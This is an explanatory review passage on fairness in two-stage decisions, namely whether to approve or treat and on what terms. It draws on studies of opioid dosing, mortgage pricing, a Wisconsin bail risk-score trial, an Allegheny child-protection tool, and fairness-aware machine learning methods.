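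Morden and colleagues suspected that doctors were both overtreating white patients and undertreating Black ones. PatientEngagementHIT's *Opioid Disparities Shed Light on Potential Implicit Bias in Medicine* quotes them as writing that nobody yet knows which group has fared better overall. They still object to race influencing the dose, which is reasonable, because a doctor can treat patients unequally even if an auditor doesn't know whom it hurt. But a hospital that wants to fix the problem has to know whether to raise one group's doses or lower the other's.

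The yes-or-no decision needs a standard too, since receiving an opioid isn't always the better outcome. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* suggests that undertreatment may partly explain why African Americans had lower overdose rates than white Americans in the 1990s and 2000s. But Nguemeni Tiako, Engel-Rebitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Unmet Pain Treatment Preference*, give reason to doubt that withholding opioids protects people. They followed 735 emergency patients with back pain or kidney stones. Among Black patients, 22% wanted an opioid but went home without a prescription, compared with 15% of white patients. Three months later, patients who had not received the opioid they wanted scored higher on a questionnaire about the risk of opioid misuse, and the link was stronger among Black patients. One possible reason is that people with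 untreated pain look for drugs elsewhere.

That evidence is suggestive at best. The original trial randomly assigned information about risk, not prescriptions, and 44% of its participants are missing from the analysis. Doctors may also have refused opioids to patients who already seemed likely to misuse them, although adjusting for a risk score taken at the start gave similar results.

Even if prescribing high doses was a mistake, cutting them now could do harm. *Opioid Tapering and Opioid Overdose, Opioid Use Disorder, and Mortality* describes inconsistent evidence. One study linked stopping opioids to fewer overdoses, while others linked reducing the dose to more overdoses. Lowering white patients' doses to match Black patients' would make the terms equal, but might leave the white patients worse off without helping anyone else.

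It is much easier to argue that fewer opioid prescriptions mean worse care in advanced cancer than in chronic pain. Opioids control pain for around 90% of people with advanced cancer, and long-term addiction matters much less in the last months of life. Chukwusa, Law-Clucas and colleagues (2025), in *Ethnic disparities in opioid prescribing for cancer pain*, studied 232,329 people with cancer in England who died between 2011 and 2021. In their last three months, Black patients received opioid prescriptions at a rate 9% lower than white patients, and South Asian patients at a rate 7% lower, after adjustment for age, type of cancer and other factors. Both groups were also more likely to make repeated emergency visits, though the study doesn't establish that undertreated pain caused those visits.

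Doctors also use opioids to treat opioid addiction, and there too researchers regard a low dose as a possible sign of poor treatment. In *Variation in Opioid Agonist Dosing in Clinical Trials by Race and Ethnicity*, Ross, Inose and colleagues (2024) studied 1,748 people who received methadone or buprenorphine in clinical trials. Black participants received lower average doses than white participants, which Ross and colleagues treat as a disparity in the quality of care. Comparing only who got the drugs would not have revealed this difference, because everyone in the study received them.

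## What happened when a decision system was changed

Few studies measure the gaps in both decisions before and after an institution changes how it decides. In a simulation, a more accurate mortgage model slightly narrowed group differences in approval but widened them in interest rates. A trial in Wisconsin courts was too small to show how the two gaps were related. In Pennsylvania, a child-protection tool narrowed racial gaps in both investigations and foster care placements.

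### A more accurate mortgage model

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) estimated what would happen if US mortgage lenders predicted default with machine learning instead of traditional statistics. The traditional model, a logit, gives each factor a fixed weight and adds up the results. The machine learning model, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees, so it can account for combinations of factors. For example, it might learn that a low income raises the risk of default much more when the loan is large relative to the value of the house. Neither model used race.

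The researchers compared the models on about 10 million mortgages from 2009 to 2013. According to their summary for VoxEU, an economics site, about 65% of white and Asian borrowers looked less risky under the new model, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

Fuster and colleagues used a simple equilibrium model of the credit market to turn risk predictions into approvals and interest rates. In models of this kind, competition pushes each borrower's interest rate down to the lender's break-even level, and the lender turns down applicants for whom no feasible rate would break even. They found that the new predictions slightly narrowed the differences in approval by helping disadvantaged groups get approved, but differences in interest rates grew, both between groups and within them.

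An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose lenders pay 3% for their funds, lose the whole loan when a borrower defaults, and can't charge more than 15%. On a one-year loan they break even when

(1 − default rate) × (1 + interest rate) = 1.03

| | Group A | Group B | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model:** 5% default risk | 80 | 40 | 8.4% |
| 16% default risk | 20 | 60 | 22.6% (denied) |
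| **New model:** 4% default risk | 70 | 20 | 7.3% |
| 8% default risk | 20 | 50 | 12.0% |
| 24% default risk | 10 | 30 | 35.5% (denied) |

Both halves of the table cover the same applicants. The old model grouped safe borrowers with less safe ones at 5%, and acceptable borrowers with hopeless ones at 16%. The new model separates them. Approval rates rise from 80% to 90% for group A and from 40% to 70% for group B, which halves the approval gap. Average interest rates were equal at 8.4%, but group A now pays 8.3% and group B pays 10.6%, a gap of 230 basis points.

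The composition effect explains only part of this. Even among people who already had loans, the gap is now about 175 basis points, because the new model moves half of those in group B to the 12% rate but only an eighth of those in group A. The groups also end up further apart on the joint measure of approvals and rates. The share of group B's applicants who would need a different outcome to match group A rises from 40% to 50%.

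Group B's new terms may not be less fair. Under the old model, both groups paid the same rate, although 6% of group B's borrowers would have defaulted, compared with 4.5% of group A's. By the profit test, the old prices favoured group B and the new ones favour neither group, even though the raw disparity grew.

Some people suspect that machine learning models infer people's race from other data. Fuster and colleagues tested this by first adding race to the logit and then switching to the random forest. If the forest's advantage came from inferring race, adding race to the logit should have produced most of the gain in accuracy. It produced less than 10%, according to their VoxEU summary. The rest came from the forest's greater flexibility, so removing proxies for race would probably do little to narrow the gap in rates.

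The two kinds of fairness conflict here, and the best explanation is that one risk score drives both approval and terms. But the result comes only from a simulation. The data include only loans that lenders had granted, so they leave out rejected applicants, who might gain most from a better model. The model also assumes that lenders pass on their better predictions in prices, which real lenders may not do. The observed comparison of fintech and traditional lenders doesn't settle whether they do, because its results on rates changed between versions.

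### A risk score for bail in Wisconsin

With a randomised trial, researchers don't have to model what decision-makers would do. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores people after an arrest on their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. The scores are based on age and criminal history but not race or sex, and a separate formula turns them into a bail recommendation.

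Court staff calculated the scores for every case, but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, so whether the judge saw the scores was close to random. The judge could release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or require cash bail. Imai and colleagues divided cash bail into small amounts (under $1,000) and large ones.

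The counts published for 1,891 cases from the trial's first year are enough to calculate two gaps, one in how often the judge required cash at all and one in how often the amount was large when the judge did.

| | Judge without the scores | Judge with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Required cash:** non-white | 27.3% | 26.3% |
| White | 23.4% | 25.0% |
| Gap (points) | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| **Large amount, if cash:** non-white | 45.1% | 49.1% |
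| White | 44.0% | 44.1% |
| Gap (points) | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| **Required cash:** men | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| Women | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Gap (points) | 5.5 | 12.0 |
| **Large amount, if cash:** men | 47.2% | 49.0% |
| Women | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Gap (points) | 15.5 | 18.7 |

The changes in the gaps could easily be due to chance. The racial gap in who had to pay cash bail narrowed and the racial gap in how much they had to pay widened, which looks like a conflict between the two kinds of fairness. Both gaps between the sexes widened. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points for the change in the racial gap in cash bail and about 18 points for the change in the racial gap in large amounts. For the sexes, the margins are about 9 and 23 points, and only 74 women in the data had to pay cash.

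A larger trial might not have shown much more about how a fairer yes-or-no decision would affect the terms, because the scores barely changed the yes-or-no decision. Judges gave signature bonds in 705 cases with the scores and 705 without them, or about 74% and 75% of cases, respectively.

Imai and colleagues also compared people who posed the same underlying risk, defined as the smallest bail that would stop a person from, say, committing a new crime. Someone who would not commit one if released on a signature bond is in the lowest category, and someone whom no amount would stop is in the highest. Judges are fair in this sense if people in the same category have the same chances of receiving each bail level, whatever their sex or race. This is one of the few fairness tests in use that cover both the yes-or-no decision and the amount.

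On this test, the scores appeared to widen an existing difference between men and women and to have little effect on racial differences. Judges became more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with risky men. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and the test relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the records include everything that affected both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour, but judges sometimes heard about jobs and family ties that the records leave out. It also assumes that higher bail never makes someone more likely to offend, which could be false if the struggle to raise the money pushes a person into crime.

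The trial's measure of "terms" is incomplete as well. Judges could also order monitoring, drug tests or staying away from a particular person or place, but the analysis leaves out these conditions. If judges replaced some cash bail with strict monitoring for one group, the counts would show only the more lenient half of the change. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial, points out that the choice between cash and a signature also doesn't settle whether a person gets out. Someone with savings may pay $500 the same day, while someone without them stays in jail.

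### Child-protection investigations in Pennsylvania

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. As with prison sentences, the later decisions follow an unfavourable first decision. After an investigation, the county may close the matter, offer or require services, monitor the family or, with a court order, remove the child from home. Removal, the harshest outcome, is itself a yes-or-no event, so it is a cruder measure of treatment than a loan amount or a dose.

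The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the child will be removed if the county investigates. For the highest scores, the system recommends an investigation by default, and a supervisor has to override the recommendation to prevent one. Different staff carry out the investigation and decide what to do next.

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared reports about Black and white children from before and after the county introduced the tool. Their main data cover 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019.

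| | Black–white gap before (points) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 10.9 | −3.3 |
| Investigated, same risk score | 6.4 | −3.1 |
| Investigated, highest scores only | about 9 | −6.0 |
| Removed within three months | 3.7 | −1.9 |
| Removed, measured against a control group | 3.5 | −1.7 |

The control group consists of reports of abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate regardless of the score. The gap hardly narrowed for these reports, though it would have if some other policy had reduced removals of Black children in all types of cases. However, the estimate that uses the control group is less precise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 0.1.

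The researchers measured removals as a share of all reports, so some narrowing at the second stage follows from narrowing at the first. Suppose a county investigates 50 of 100 reports about Black children and 40 of 100 about white children, and one in ten investigations in each group ends in removal. If the county instead investigates 40 of the reports about Black children, removals of Black children fall from five to four, the same number as for white children, even though investigators and courts behave as before.

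That arithmetic explains only part of the change in Allegheny. About 44% of reports led to an investigation and 5.4% to a removal within three months, so at most about one investigation in eight led to a removal in that time. If the affected investigations had been typical, a fall of 3.3 points in the investigation gap would have narrowed the removal gap by only 0.4 points, a quarter of the narrowing that Rittenhouse and colleagues found. The tool must have changed which children the county investigated as well as how many, unless the later decisions also changed for some other reason.

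Rittenhouse and colleagues favour the first explanation, because the tool had no direct role in removals. The county could have investigated fewer Black children at high risk of removal, more white children at high risk, or both. They lean towards more white children, because missed cases, meaning reports that staff screened out but where the child was removed within six months, fell by 22% for white children and only 11% for Black children. But in absolute terms the two falls were nearly equal, at about a third of a percentage point each, from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports about white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of reports about Black children.

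The estimates for 2015 to 2019 suggest that, before adjustment for the year, the removal rate fell by about 1.4 percentage points for reports about Black children and rose by about 0.5 points for reports about white children. Part of the gap therefore closed because the county removed white children from their homes more often. Whether that was an improvement depends on whether those children were in danger.

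To check whether families were better off, the researchers also counted investigations that ended without a removal. These fell from 37.0% to 35.6% of reports about white children and from 42.8% to 41.2% of reports about Black children, so the gap between the groups barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.6 percentage points. Such investigations became more common among the highest-scoring reports, though Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that families can benefit from an investigation even if the child stays at home.

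All of these measures use removal as a sign that a child was in danger. If courts and investigators remove Black children too readily, some of those mistakes count as successes. The score has the same weakness because it was trained on past removals, which is close to outcome feedback. The Pulitzer Center describes research suggesting that the tool on its own would have recommended investigating two thirds of Black children and about half of all others. The county never used it that way, and the Allegheny results come from staff and software together.

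The case for a real effect is fairly good, because the gap in investigations narrowed most for the reports that the default covered. But there are other reasons for caution. The gap narrowed sharply in the tool's first year but partly returned later, except among the highest-scoring reports. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), an earlier evaluation found no "large or consistent" differences in results between racial groups. Two of the new study's three authors also built the tool and still work with the county.

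That default may be essential. When Kentucky began recommending in 2011 that judges not require money bail from lower-risk defendants, judges were free to ignore the advice. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation raised the share released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Judges with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. The estimates cover whether judges required money bail, not how much, so they can't show what happened to the terms. But they show how a recommendation that ignores race can widen a racial gap in the first decision, in which case there would be no gain in fairness there to improve the terms.

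### Reinforcing, independent or conflicting

| Change | Gap in the yes-or-no decision | Gap in the terms | Relation | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for mortgages (simulated) | Slightly narrower | Wider | Conflicting | One score behind both decisions |
| Risk scores for bail, by race | 3.9 to 1.3 points | 1.1 to 5.0 points | Unclear | Little effect on either decision |
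| Risk scores for bail, by sex | 5.5 to 12.0 points | 15.5 to 18.7 points | Unclear | Little effect on either decision |
| Child-protection tool | Narrower by 3.3 points | Narrower by 1.7 points | Reinforcing, in one direction | Composition effect |

None of the cases shows that fairness in decisions and fairness in terms are independent of each other. The margins of error in the bail trial, which may seem the best evidence of independence, are wide enough to include large effects in either direction.

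Of the three changes, only Allegheny's was confined to the first decision. In the mortgage simulation the new score also set the prices, and in Dane County the same judge saw the scores and chose both the type of bail and the amount. The Allegheny result is therefore the most direct evidence that a fairer yes-or-no decision can make later treatment more equal.

The result might have looked different with a different denominator. In the earlier example, the county investigates 50 Black children and removes five. If it drops ten minor investigations that would never have led to a removal, it still removes five Black children, but now out of 40 investigated. The removal rate among investigated Black children rises from 10% to 12.5%, while the rate for white children stays at 10%. Someone who studied only investigated families would see a new gap and conclude that the two kinds of fairness conflict.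 Studies of loan pricing usually look only at approved borrowers, so they are more likely to find conflict than studies that count everyone who applied.

There is even less evidence on whether fairer terms lead to fairer yes-or-no decisions. The nearest example is Massachusetts, where judges have had to consider people's finances when setting bond amounts since 2017. An affordable bond should keep more poor defendants out of jail. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) cites a Harvard Kennedy School report that found the share of white people held before trial fell by 40%, but the share of Black people by only 3.1%. These figures don't show whether bond amounts became more equal. If the amounts did, the gap in detention widened anyway; if not, judges may have applied the new rule mainly to white defendants.

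## Methods that try to make both decisions fair

Researchers have built methods that make several predictions fair at once, learn fair decision rules from past decisions, or adjust approvals so that groups receive equal amounts of money. Each solves part of the lender's problem, but none of the methods below decides both who gets a loan and on what terms while accounting for how those terms affect repayment.

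### The joint problem

A lender that wants both decisions to be fair has to choose an approval rule, which sets D, and a terms rule, which sets Z. One way to write the problem is to maximize

E[U(D, Z, Y(Z))]

subject to three limits:

- Approval gap: |P(D = 1 | S = A) − P(D = 1 | S = B)| ≤ α
- Raw treatment disparity: |E[Z | D = 1, S = A] − E[Z | D = 1, S = B]| ≤ β
- Harm: P(D = 1 and Y(Z) = 0 | S = s) ≤ γ for each group s

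U is whatever the lender or regulator wants more of, such as profit or borrowers' welfare. Y(Z) is the outcome an applicant would have under terms Z, so the problem takes into account that the terms themselves can cause defaults. The harm limit caps the share of each group's applicants who end up with a loan they can't repay.

Many lenders approve applicants first and set the terms afterwards, but trying to make the two decisions fair in that order can fail. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000, pays 3% for its funds, and loses the whole amount when a borrower defaults. At 7% interest, only 2% of applicants would default, whatever their credit history. But the lender has always charged people with short histories 12%, and at that rate 10% of them default.

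| | Group A | Group B | Usual rate | Defaults at that rate | Profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 80 | 40 | 7% | 2% | $18.60 |
| Short credit history | 20 | 60 | 12% | 10% | −$22.00 |

The lender first looks for the most profitable approvals that give both groups the same approval rate, taking its usual interest rates as given. It approves 40 people with long histories in each group and stops there, because approving one more person from each group would earn $18.60 in group A but lose $22 in group B. It then checks the terms and finds that all 80 borrowers pay 7%. The gaps in approvals and terms are both zero, and the profit is $1,488.

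The two-step lender passes both fairness tests but turns away 120 good customers. If it had chosen approvals and rates together, it would have approved all 200 applicants at 7%. Both gaps would still be zero, only 2% of borrowers would default, and the profit would be $3,720.

Setting the terms first would have worked here, but it doesn't always work. In the earlier example, a regulator ordered a single rate of 7%, and the lender responded by denying every high-risk applicant.

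The lender also has to find out that people with short histories would default less at 7%. It can't learn this from its records, because none of those people has paid 7%. A complete method therefore has to account for both selective labels and terms that change outcomes.

### When one task makes another less fair

In multi-task learning, one model makes several predictions. The tasks share the first layers of a neural network, and each has its own final layers. A lender could use such a model to predict repayment and a suitable loan amount together. Sharing layers often improves accuracy, but *Discriminatory Transfer* (2017) reported, using a dataset about crime in US communities, that it could also make predictions less fair.

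Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, compared training one model on two tasks with training a separate model for each. On the Adult census data, the tasks were to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 and whether they had any capital gains. Joint training reduced errors on capital gains by about 1%, but increased the difference between men's and women's false-positive rates on that task from 6.6 to 7.4 percentage points. On photographs of celebrities, joint training widened the gap between the sexes in predictions of who was "attractive" and slightly narrowed it in predictions of who was smiling.

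Their remedy penalizes the model for unequal false-positive rates and divides the penalty between parts of the network. The part of the penalty from people who are negative cases for only one task adjusts that task's own layers, and the rest adjusts the shared layers. On the Adult data, the gap for income fell to 0.8 percentage points, from 7.2 under joint training without a penalty. Errors also fell slightly on both tasks.

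They also tested it on German Credit. The two tasks, predicting whether a loan was good and whether its amount was above 2,000 marks, look much like a lender's two decisions. The gap between the sexes fell from 1.5 to 0.3 percentage points for the first task and from 0.8 to 0.3 for the second. These changes are very small for a test set of 200 people. The set probably included about 24 women with bad loans, so classifying one of them differently would change the women's false-positive rate by about four points.

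*FairBranch* (Roy, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of damage "bias transfer" and measures it as a task's unfairness in the joint model minus its unfairness in a model trained for that task alone. The paper attributes bias transfer to the tasks' fairness penalties, which can pull the shared parameters in opposing directions.

Suppose the shared layers have only two parameters. The approval task's fairness penalty pulls them in the direction (1, 0) and the loan-amount task's penalty pulls in the direction (−1, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding them up gives −1, and a negative number means that a small step in one direction makes the other task less fair. The correction removes the conflicting part of the first direction:

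(1, 0) − (−1/2) × (−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

A step in the direction (0.5, 0.5) still makes approvals fairer and, to a first approximation, does not change the fairness of loan amounts. The method corrects the second direction in the same way. It makes these corrections only within groups of tasks that have learned similar parameters, and this grouping also limits conflicts over accuracy.

In tests on US census data and celebrity photographs, the average bias transfer under this method was between −0.004 and zero, compared with up to 0.040 for methods that ignored fairness. The tests used up to 31 tasks, all binary, and some individual tasks still became less fair. *Learning to Teach Fairness-aware Deep Multi-task Learning* (Roy and Ntoutsi, 2022) describes an earlier method, which trains a second network that selects accuracy or fairness as the training goal for each task at each step. This method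 improved fairness by 12% to 19% over the best existing methods.

These conflicts come from the shared network. A lender could avoid them by training two separate models, but it would lose any accuracy gained from sharing and could still face the conflicts over profit and the mix of borrowers.

### Equal errors are a poor goal for terms

Loan amounts and interest rates are numbers, so a lender needs a method that covers numerical predictions as well as yes-or-no ones. *FairMT* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) applies one fairness limit to yes-or-no tasks, tasks with several classes and numerical tasks together. For numerical tasks, it compares each group's average error with that of the group the model predicts best. If the average error is $500 for men and $800 for women, the penalty is based on the $300 difference. The penalty applies only to the women's predictions, so the model can't reduce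 it by predicting men's amounts less accurately.

The method then gives the tasks' penalties weights that add up to one. For two tasks with penalties of 0.3 and 0.1, the weights might be 0.75 and 0.25, or 1 and 0 if the user sets the method to focus more on the task with the larger penalty.

The researchers tested it on online comments, where the model made yes-or-no judgements and rated how toxic each comment was. The racial gap in equalized odds was 10.1 percentage points, compared with 22.9 for a multi-task method that ignores fairness. The largest difference between the racial groups' distributions of toxicity ratings was 23.9 points, compared with 42.7. Accuracy was almost the same for both methods. The researchers did not test the method on lending.

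A lending model can satisfy the fairness limit and still repeat unequal terms, because its errors are measured against the bank's past loans. Suppose a bank has lent $10,000 to men and $8,000 to women with the same income. A model that predicts every past loan amount exactly makes no errors for either sex, so it satisfies the limit while repeating the $2,000 difference. Requiring equal errors makes much less sense for terms, which the bank itself chose, than for repayment, which the bank needs to predict. The same objection applies to the German Credit test, which used the size of the past loan as the correct answer for its second task.

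The method can handle missing labels by leaving a person out of any task for which they have no label. A lender could do this for denied applicants, who have no loan terms or repayment record. But this doesn't correct for the fact that the lender's own decisions determined which labels are missing. None of these multi-task methods models how a change in terms would affect repayment.

### Matching people by rank

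Demographic parity avoids the problem with past terms, because it compares groups' predictions with each other and not with what the bank did before. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Fairness in Multi-Task Learning via Wasserstein Barycenters*, apply strong demographic parity to a numerical prediction and a yes-or-no score at the same time. Their method adjusts the predictions of a finished model in three steps:

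1. Find the person's rank within her own group.
2. Look up the prediction at that rank in every group.
3. Average those predictions, weighting each group by its size.

Suppose the model predicts a loan of $8,000 for a woman who ranks above 60% of women, and $11,000 for a man who ranks above 60% of men. If the groups are equally large, the adjusted prediction for both is the average, $9,500. People keep their order within their group, and both groups end up with the same distribution of predictions. Among all predictions that give the two groups the same distribution, these have the lowest squared error.

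The researchers tested the method on 58,650 people in California, predicting income and whether a person had recently moved. They measured unfairness by the largest difference between men's and women's cumulative distributions. This difference fell from 0.109 to 0.018 for income and from 0.080 to 0.018 for moving, with little loss of accuracy. On COMPAS, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.29 to 0.05 for both reoffending and violent reoffending, but accuracy fell somewhat more than in the California tests.

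The Californian results include another case in which training for one task worsened the results on another. A model trained only to predict moving had an unfairness of 0.042. Joint training, tuned to favour the income task, raised that to 0.080 and made the predictions of moving less accurate. The later adjustment removed most of the unfairness but did not restore the accuracy.

The method makes each prediction fair separately, which is not enough for a lender. For example, a lender might approve everyone with a high score and lend them the amount the model predicts.

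| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, $15,000 | 50 | 0 |
| High score, $5,000 | 0 | 50 |
| Low score, $15,000 | 0 | 50 |
| Low score, $5,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Average loan among approved applicants | $15,000 | $5,000 |

In both groups, half the applicants have high scores and half have a predicted loan of $15,000. Both predictions satisfy strong demographic parity, but the approved borrowers in group A get three times as much as those in the other group. To prevent this, the lender would have to equalize the joint distribution of scores and amounts across groups. The researchers mention this as a possible extension but don't expect it to have a similarly simple formula, because their method relies on ranks, which are straightforward only for one number at a time.

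The ranking step needs only people's characteristics and groups, so a lender could include denied applicants in it, but the underlying predictions would still rest on data from borrowers it had approved. The method also cannot account for a borrower who could repay $8,000 but not $9,500.

### Fair decisions and fair benefits

The methods so far adjust predictions. *Policy learning* uses records of past decisions to choose a better rule for making them. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, do this for yes-or-no decisions and allow for the possibility that the past decisions were discriminatory. They distinguish two kinds of fairness:

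- *Action fairness* requires the decision to be independent of the person's group. It is the equivalent of demographic parity.
- *Value fairness* concerns the average value that each group gets from the decisions. One version limits the difference between groups, and another makes the worse-off group's value as high as possible.

Researchers can estimate what a new rule would achieve by reweighting the old records. If a lender approved one in five applicants of some kind and the new rule would approve them all, each approved applicant's record counts five times. Researchers can also predict outcomes with a model, or combine the two approaches.

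They compared several rules on simulated data modelled on credit decisions.

| Rule | Value for the first group | Value for the second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | 0.74 | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| Action fairness | 0.01 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| Action fairness, best for the worse-off group | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Making the decisions fair removed nearly all of the first group's value. This can happen when the same decision helps people in one group and harms similar people in the other, because a rule that must treat them alike cannot benefit both. The averages imply that the second group makes up about 70% of the population, so the rule that maximizes the average favours that group.

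The last rule satisfies action fairness and gives both groups the same value. But compared with the unrestricted rule in the first row, it halves the second group's value without raising the first group's. A regulator who looked only at the two gaps would miss this loss and consider the rule a complete success.

The conflict was much milder in real data from the Oregon health insurance experiment, which offered free public insurance to low-income adults. The researchers used the data to learn whom to insure. Action fairness between the sexes reduced the estimated value from 0.101 to 0.093 for men and from 0.165 to 0.160 for women.

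They also prove that helping the worse-off group involves no trade-off if the rule may use people's groups and nothing else limits it. The rule can then make the best decision for each person, and therefore for each group. A trade-off arises only when the rule is restricted, for example by action fairness or, for most lenders, a budget.

It matters whose value the rule counts. In the lending example, the outcome is the lender's profit, so equal value would mean that the groups are equally profitable per applicant. That is a poor measure of how much the borrowers benefit.

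Policy learning handles selective labels better than the other methods, but only under strong assumptions. The records must include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of approval. A lender with a firm cutoff violates the second assumption because it has no approved applicants below the cutoff to reweight.

The method covers only a yes-or-no action and takes the terms as given. A natural extension would treat "no loan", "a loan at 7%" and "a loan at 12%" as three actions, but each kind of applicant would need some chance of receiving each one. In the example with short credit histories, everyone had paid 12%, so no reweighting could show how they would do at 7%.

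### Equal aid and equal results

Equal decisions and equal results can also conflict when a decision helps everyone. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) studies housing for homeless people in Los Angeles County. In 2022, the county had over 69,000 homeless people and around 30,000 permanent housing units. A survey scores each person's vulnerability from 0 to 17, and case managers use the score to recommend permanent supportive housing for people with severe needs or rapid rehousing for people with moderate needs. In 2018, a committee of the county's homelessness agency reported that Black people got housing resources at the same rate as white people but returned to homelessness more often.

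The researchers prove that equal rates of aid produce equal results only if

share who get aid × (effect in group B − effect in group A) = group A's result without aid − group B's result without aid

Suppose that without aid, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would avoid returning to homelessness. Housing raises a person's chance of doing so by 10 percentage points in group A and 50 in group B.

| Share of each group that gets housing | Group A avoids homelessness | Group B avoids homelessness |
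|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 55% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 70% | 67% | 75% |

The results match only when exactly half of each group gets housing. If housing helped both groups equally, say by 30 points, the gap would stay at 20 points as long as the same share of each group got housing. To close it, the agency would have to house 67 more people per 100 in group B than in group A. If it had only 40 homes for two groups of 100 people, even giving all of them to group B would not close the gap.

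Agencies often allocate aid by vulnerability score, which can leave a gap in results between groups even if the score is equally accurate for all of them. Jo and colleagues show that a policy that also considers how much the aid would help each person can reduce this gap, though it may pass over the most vulnerable people in favour of those who would gain more. A policy that uses people's groups can reduce the gap at least as much as one that uses every other characteristic. It can close the gap completely if aid to everyone in the worse-off groups would raise their results by at least the original gap, assuming there is enough aid.

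Their definitions of fair allocation cover several kinds of aid, so an agency could use them to check whether Black and white people get permanent supportive housing equally often, but the proofs compare only aid with no aid. The definitions also separate what an agency recommends from what a person receives. Caseworkers have described Black clients who were recommended for housing but could not find a landlord to accept them. A woman whose loan depends on finding a guarantor is in a similar position.

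Unlike the multi-task methods, this framework includes the effect of the decision on the outcome. It assumes that the results with and without aid are known, so it doesn't solve the selective labels problem. An agency would have to estimate those results, under the same assumptions as in policy learning.

### Equal funding and a menu of loans

Pichler and colleagues used a lottery to equalize the amount of money per applicant. Their method sets four probabilities: the chance of approval for men and for women, each with and without the model's recommendation. If the model recommends equal shares of men and women, and the women ask for 10% more on average, as in the simulation, the lender can equalize funding by approving every recommended man and turning down one in eleven of the recommended women at random. A recommended woman who asks for $450,000 is as likely to be turned down as one who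 asks for $650,000, although only the second request adds to the gap.

The calculation is fast because accuracy and average funding are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so finding the best ones is a *linear program*, a type of problem that standard software solves easily. But the method requires data on which approvals were correct, so it doesn't handle selective labels, and it assumes that people repay or default regardless of their terms. In a second loan simulation, which included interest costs, none of the rules tested fully closed the gap on new data.

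The same mathematics could cover both decisions if the lender had a short menu of loans. For each kind of applicant, the lender would choose the probabilities of offering no loan, a loan at 7% or a loan at 12%. Expected profit, approval rates and defaults are weighted sums of these probabilities. The average interest rate among borrowers is harder to deal with because it is a ratio, but if approval rates must be equal, the lender can compare the groups' total rates per applicant instead. In the example with short credit histories, the program would find the best solution, which is to offer everyone 7%.

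To do so, it would need to know how often each kind of applicant defaults on each loan in the menu, which the lender's records don't include. The lender could find out by offering 7% loans to some randomly chosen people with short histories. This would cost the lender a modest amount if most of them repay.

### Testing both decisions in practice

Regulators can test both decisions without solving the joint problem. In September 2023, Colorado's Division of Insurance published a draft rule for life insurers that use outside consumer data or algorithms. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and run one test on approvals and another on premiums. An insurer that found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or at least 5% in the premium per $1,000 of cover, would have to investigate which data caused it.

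Testing approvals and prices separately detects an insurer that approves groups equally but overcharges one of them, but it can miss smaller gaps that add up. For example, if an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 86% of Black applicants, and charges the Black customers 4% more, each gap is below its test's threshold.

If an insurer closes an approval gap by accepting more people in poor health, the composition effect could also make it fail the premium test, unless the test adjusts for health.

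US lenders have less reason to run such tests since the CFPB's April 2026 rule on disparate impact, which still faces a legal challenge.

The ban on disparate treatment is a problem for several of these methods. Matching people by rank and equalizing funding both require the lender to know an applicant's group when it decides, and to treat otherwise identical applicants differently because of their group. Frauen and colleagues' action-fair rules use people's groups only during training, so a lender could apply them without knowing an applicant's race or sex. That makes them easier to defend, but in the credit simulation they left one group with almost nothing.
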